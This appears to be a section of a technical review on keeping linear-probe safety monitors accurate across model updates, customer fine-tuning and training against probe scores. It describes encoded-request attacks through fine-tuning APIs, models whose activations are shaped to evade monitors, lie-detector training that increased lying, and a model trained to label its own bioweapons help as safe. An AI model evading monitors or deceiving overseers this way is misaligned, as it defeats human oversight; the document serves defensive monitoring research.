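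A probe can stay accurate despite a large change in the direction it relies on. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, took probes for harmful requests from four base models and applied each to two successors of its model, the developer's assistant version and a reasoning model trained on text from DeepSeek-R1. The direction separating safe from unsafe prompts turned by 17 to 35 degrees, yet AUROC changed by only −0.011 to +0.027 on familiar data. The old probe loses little because AUROC changes slowly when the two groups are already well separated. On the Llama reasoning model, the old probe kept 88% of the separation that a newly trained probe achieved, and its AUROC was 0.897, compared with 0.930 for the new probe.

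False alarms again changed more than the ranking did. The probes flagged 29% to 42% of harmless but harmful-sounding prompts with the base models and 38% to 68% with the reasoning models. Tsatsos used the probe's default threshold rather than setting one for a chosen false-positive rate, so a tuned system could have much lower false-alarm rates.

Transfer isn't always this good. In *Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot* (2026), a probe trained on assistant models had an AUROC of only 0.717 and 0.700 on the Mistral and Llama base models. That test moved the probe from the later model to the earlier one, so it matters less to an operator installing an update.

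### Why some studies find larger losses

Duan found much more damage to the ranking itself. The study applied fixed probes to Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B after 12 kinds of update and counted how often AUROC fell by at least 0.05. It fell that much in 1.9% of cases after quantization, which stores the weights in fewer bits, but in 43% after LoRA training and 54% after LoRA training on a quantized model. Drops of this size occurred in 57% of cases for probes that detect private information, compared with 8% for probes that separate unsafe requests from harmless ones that resemble them.

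The median AUROC loss in Shire and Kim's own LoRA experiments was about 0.009, a quarter of Duan's 0.037. They could not explain the difference because the models, data and training all differed.

One possible cause is where the probes read. Duan's probes used only the last token, at six fixed layers, while Shire and Kim averaged over the whole prompt at the layer that had worked best. *Represented but misread* (2026) suggests that this choice matters. In a task about who wrote a text, probes moved between base and retrained models with little loss when they read the text itself, but did worse at the position where the model forms its answer. Shire and Kim also tried reading the last position, and the AUROC loss in one comparison grew to 0.048, though they also chose new layers for that test. If last-token probes degrade faster when the model is retrained, the suffix probe that Cunningham,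 Peng and colleagues used would need refitting more often than one that averages over the prompt.

Developers can also make the probe's input depend less on the model version. In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026), ordinary probes on Qwen2.5-3B lost roughly 8 to 10 points of AUROC after LoRA training. Probes that used the angles between each activation and a shared set of reference activations lost less than 5 points on average. A version with local reference points also helped on that model but hurt performance on the 7-billion-parameter one.

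### Repairing an old probe

The simplest repair is to reset the threshold. Shire and Kim ran 1,000 stored harmless prompts through each updated model and chose the threshold that flagged 1% of them. In the nine comparisons where they report this repair, the false-positive rate returned to between 0.98 and 1.02 times its target, with no new labels. But detection did not always recover. After the largest shift in the table, the probe caught 35.1% of harmful prompts with the new threshold, compared with 39.6% before the update.

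Duan repaired the ranking without labels by running the same prompts through both models and fitting a matrix A that maps new activations back to old ones. The old probe then computes

score = σ(w·(A h_new) + b)

This recovered at least half of the lost AUROC, or brought it back above 0.70, in all 111 cases that needed repair. But Shire and Kim found that such a map often leaves the threshold wrong. The false-positive rate missed its target by a factor of more than 1.5 in all 27 cases with one way of fitting the map, and in 13 of them with another. An operator who uses a map still has to reset the threshold afterward.

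If the labeled examples still apply, training a new probe is probably better. It recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUROC in Duan's tests. In all eight of Tsatsos's comparisons, a probe trained on the successor did better than the original probe did on the base model. Wu and Wei found that new probes for true and false statements made fewer errors on the later OLMo-3 versions than on the base model, however many labels they used. Labels on users' prompts should carry over from one version to the next, but labels on a model's lies may not, because the new version may lie in different situations.

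### When a customer does the fine-tuning

A company that sells fine-tuning serves many versions of one model, each trained on data chosen by a customer. Even brief training can raise a probe's false-positive rate. When Shire and Kim fine-tuned Mistral-7B for 25 steps, the rate at the worst layer rose to 1.6 times its target with general instructions and 21 times with safety data. Training for 100 steps did less damage than training for 25, so the length of a customer's training run is a poor guide to the risk. Each result comes from a single run.

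Some customers may also use fine-tuning to hide harmful requests by teaching the model to read encoded text. A text classifier receives only the encoded version, but a probe reads the activations of a model that has learned to understand it. He and colleagues trained probes on the original Llama-3.1-8B and applied them unchanged to versions fine-tuned to read five encodings. AUROC was up to 98.85%, against 99.90% on plain text. It was about 60% on the original model, which could not read the encodings, so the probe's result depended on the model understanding the text. He and colleagues report only AUROC for this test, so an operator would still have to check whether the old threshold works on each fine-tuned version.

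*Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks* (2025) tested a monitor built for this situation. The researchers fine-tuned many copies of Llama-3.1-70B, some for harmless purposes and some to answer encoded harmful requests. They trained one linear probe on activations from several of these copies together, then tested it on copies that used other encodings. The table gives the share of harmful requests caught:

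| Monitor | Two new encodings of familiar types | One new type of encoding |
|---|---|---|
| Probe | 96.8% and 99.3% | 99.5% |
| Fine-tuned model, asked to judge the request | 99.7% and 88.5% | 99.7% |
| Claude, prompted | 100% and 80.7% | 100% |
| OpenAI's text moderation classifier | 0% and 0.2% | 0% |

The probe was the most consistent, with at least 99.6% accuracy on the harmless fine-tuned models. The prompted monitors did better on two of the three encodings, but they had instructions to reject encoded messages, so they did not need to understand the requests. Using the fine-tuned model as a judge is also risky because the customer controls its training.

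Every encoded request in the test was harmful, so the probe could have done well by treating any encoded text as dangerous. He and colleagues provide better evidence that a probe can detect the harm itself. Their probe did little better than guessing when the model could not read the text, which suggests that the encoding alone did not reveal whether the text was harmful.

The two studies also had different results on training data. The probe from He et al. needed no examples from the fine-tuned models. The 2025 probe did poorly on new encodings when it was trained only on plain text, but improved sharply once its training data included one type of encoding. The 2025 study measured accuracy at a threshold, so part of the probe's failure could be due to shifted scores rather than worse ranking. Neither study tested its probe against a customer who knew about it and tried to avoid it, or tested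 a LoRA monitor on the encoded requests.

### When the score becomes a training target

Research has shown that a model's activations can be shaped to escape monitors that read them. Developers who train a model on a monitor's score therefore need to work out what that score still means afterward.

*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) used probe scores to train models to be less harmful or more honest. When the probe stayed fixed, the model's score improved but much of the harmful behavior remained. Repeatedly refitting the probe as the model changed substantially reduced harmful answers, with little loss of general ability. A new probe trained on the resulting model detected the unwanted property about as well as one trained on the original model.

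This is encouraging for anyone who has to monitor such a model later, but the old probe's low scores would no longer be good evidence of safety. The models also didn't always learn what a developer would want. When asked for a bomb tutorial, one model gave a recipe for a "bomb dish" of chicken fajitas instead of refusing.

The study trained a probe alongside a LoRA adapter, but that adapter was meant to change the model's behavior. In a LoRA probe, the adapter helps the monitor detect misbehavior, and no study covered here tests whether that makes the monitor harder to evade. The result therefore supports refitting a probe during training, but not choosing a LoRA probe over a linear one.

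A detector that is good enough to flag suspicious cases for a reviewer may be too weak to use in training. In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (2025), a lie detector screened the answers used to train a model, and training rewarded deceptive answers that it missed over truthful ones. The trained model lied more when the detector caught fewer lies. The increase was sharp with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning, and much smaller with DPO, which learns from pairs of preferred and rejected answers.

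Most training doesn't use a probe's score. FAR.AI, an AI safety research group, argues in *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2026) that under ordinary reinforcement learning, hiding misbehavior from probes should be harder than hiding it from text monitors. Such training rewards outputs, so it puts less pressure on the activations, and suppressing an internal representation tends to damage the model's abilities. The group reports experiments that support this view, but it still considers robustness under training pressure an open question and recommends using both kinds of monitor.

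### Maintaining a monitor in practice

A developer should not use the deployment monitor to train the model, even indirectly. For example, choosing the trained version that the monitor flags least often may select the one whose misbehavior it misses most. If training needs a probe, the developer can fit a separate one and keep refitting it.

A second monitor that is not used in training or model selection can then check the first. It should have different training data and preferably a different input, such as text if the main monitor reads activations. Using another copy of the monitored model as the second monitor is riskier. FAR.AI deliberately trained a model that judged nearly all transcripts accurately but always labeled its own help with bioweapons as safe.

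The threshold needs to be checked again after every update, including each customer's fine-tuning, and AUROC is not enough for this. Across 156 combinations of update and layer, Shire and Kim found that a check based on AUROC detected 2% of the cases where the false-positive rate had doubled or halved. Counting how many stored harmless prompts crossed the old threshold detected 94%, but also gave a false alarm in 11% of the other cases.

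A lower target false-positive rate requires a larger stored set of harmless prompts. With 1,000 prompts and a 1% target, only about ten score above the threshold, and the true rate will typically differ from the target by about a third. At a 0.1% target, only about one would score above it, so an operator would need 10,000 prompts for the same relative precision. These prompts should resemble current traffic, and outsiders should not be able to alter them. The operator also needs a stored set of labeled harmful prompts, because resetting the threshold on harmless ones can restore the false-positive rate exactly while the monitor catches fewer harmful prompts than before.
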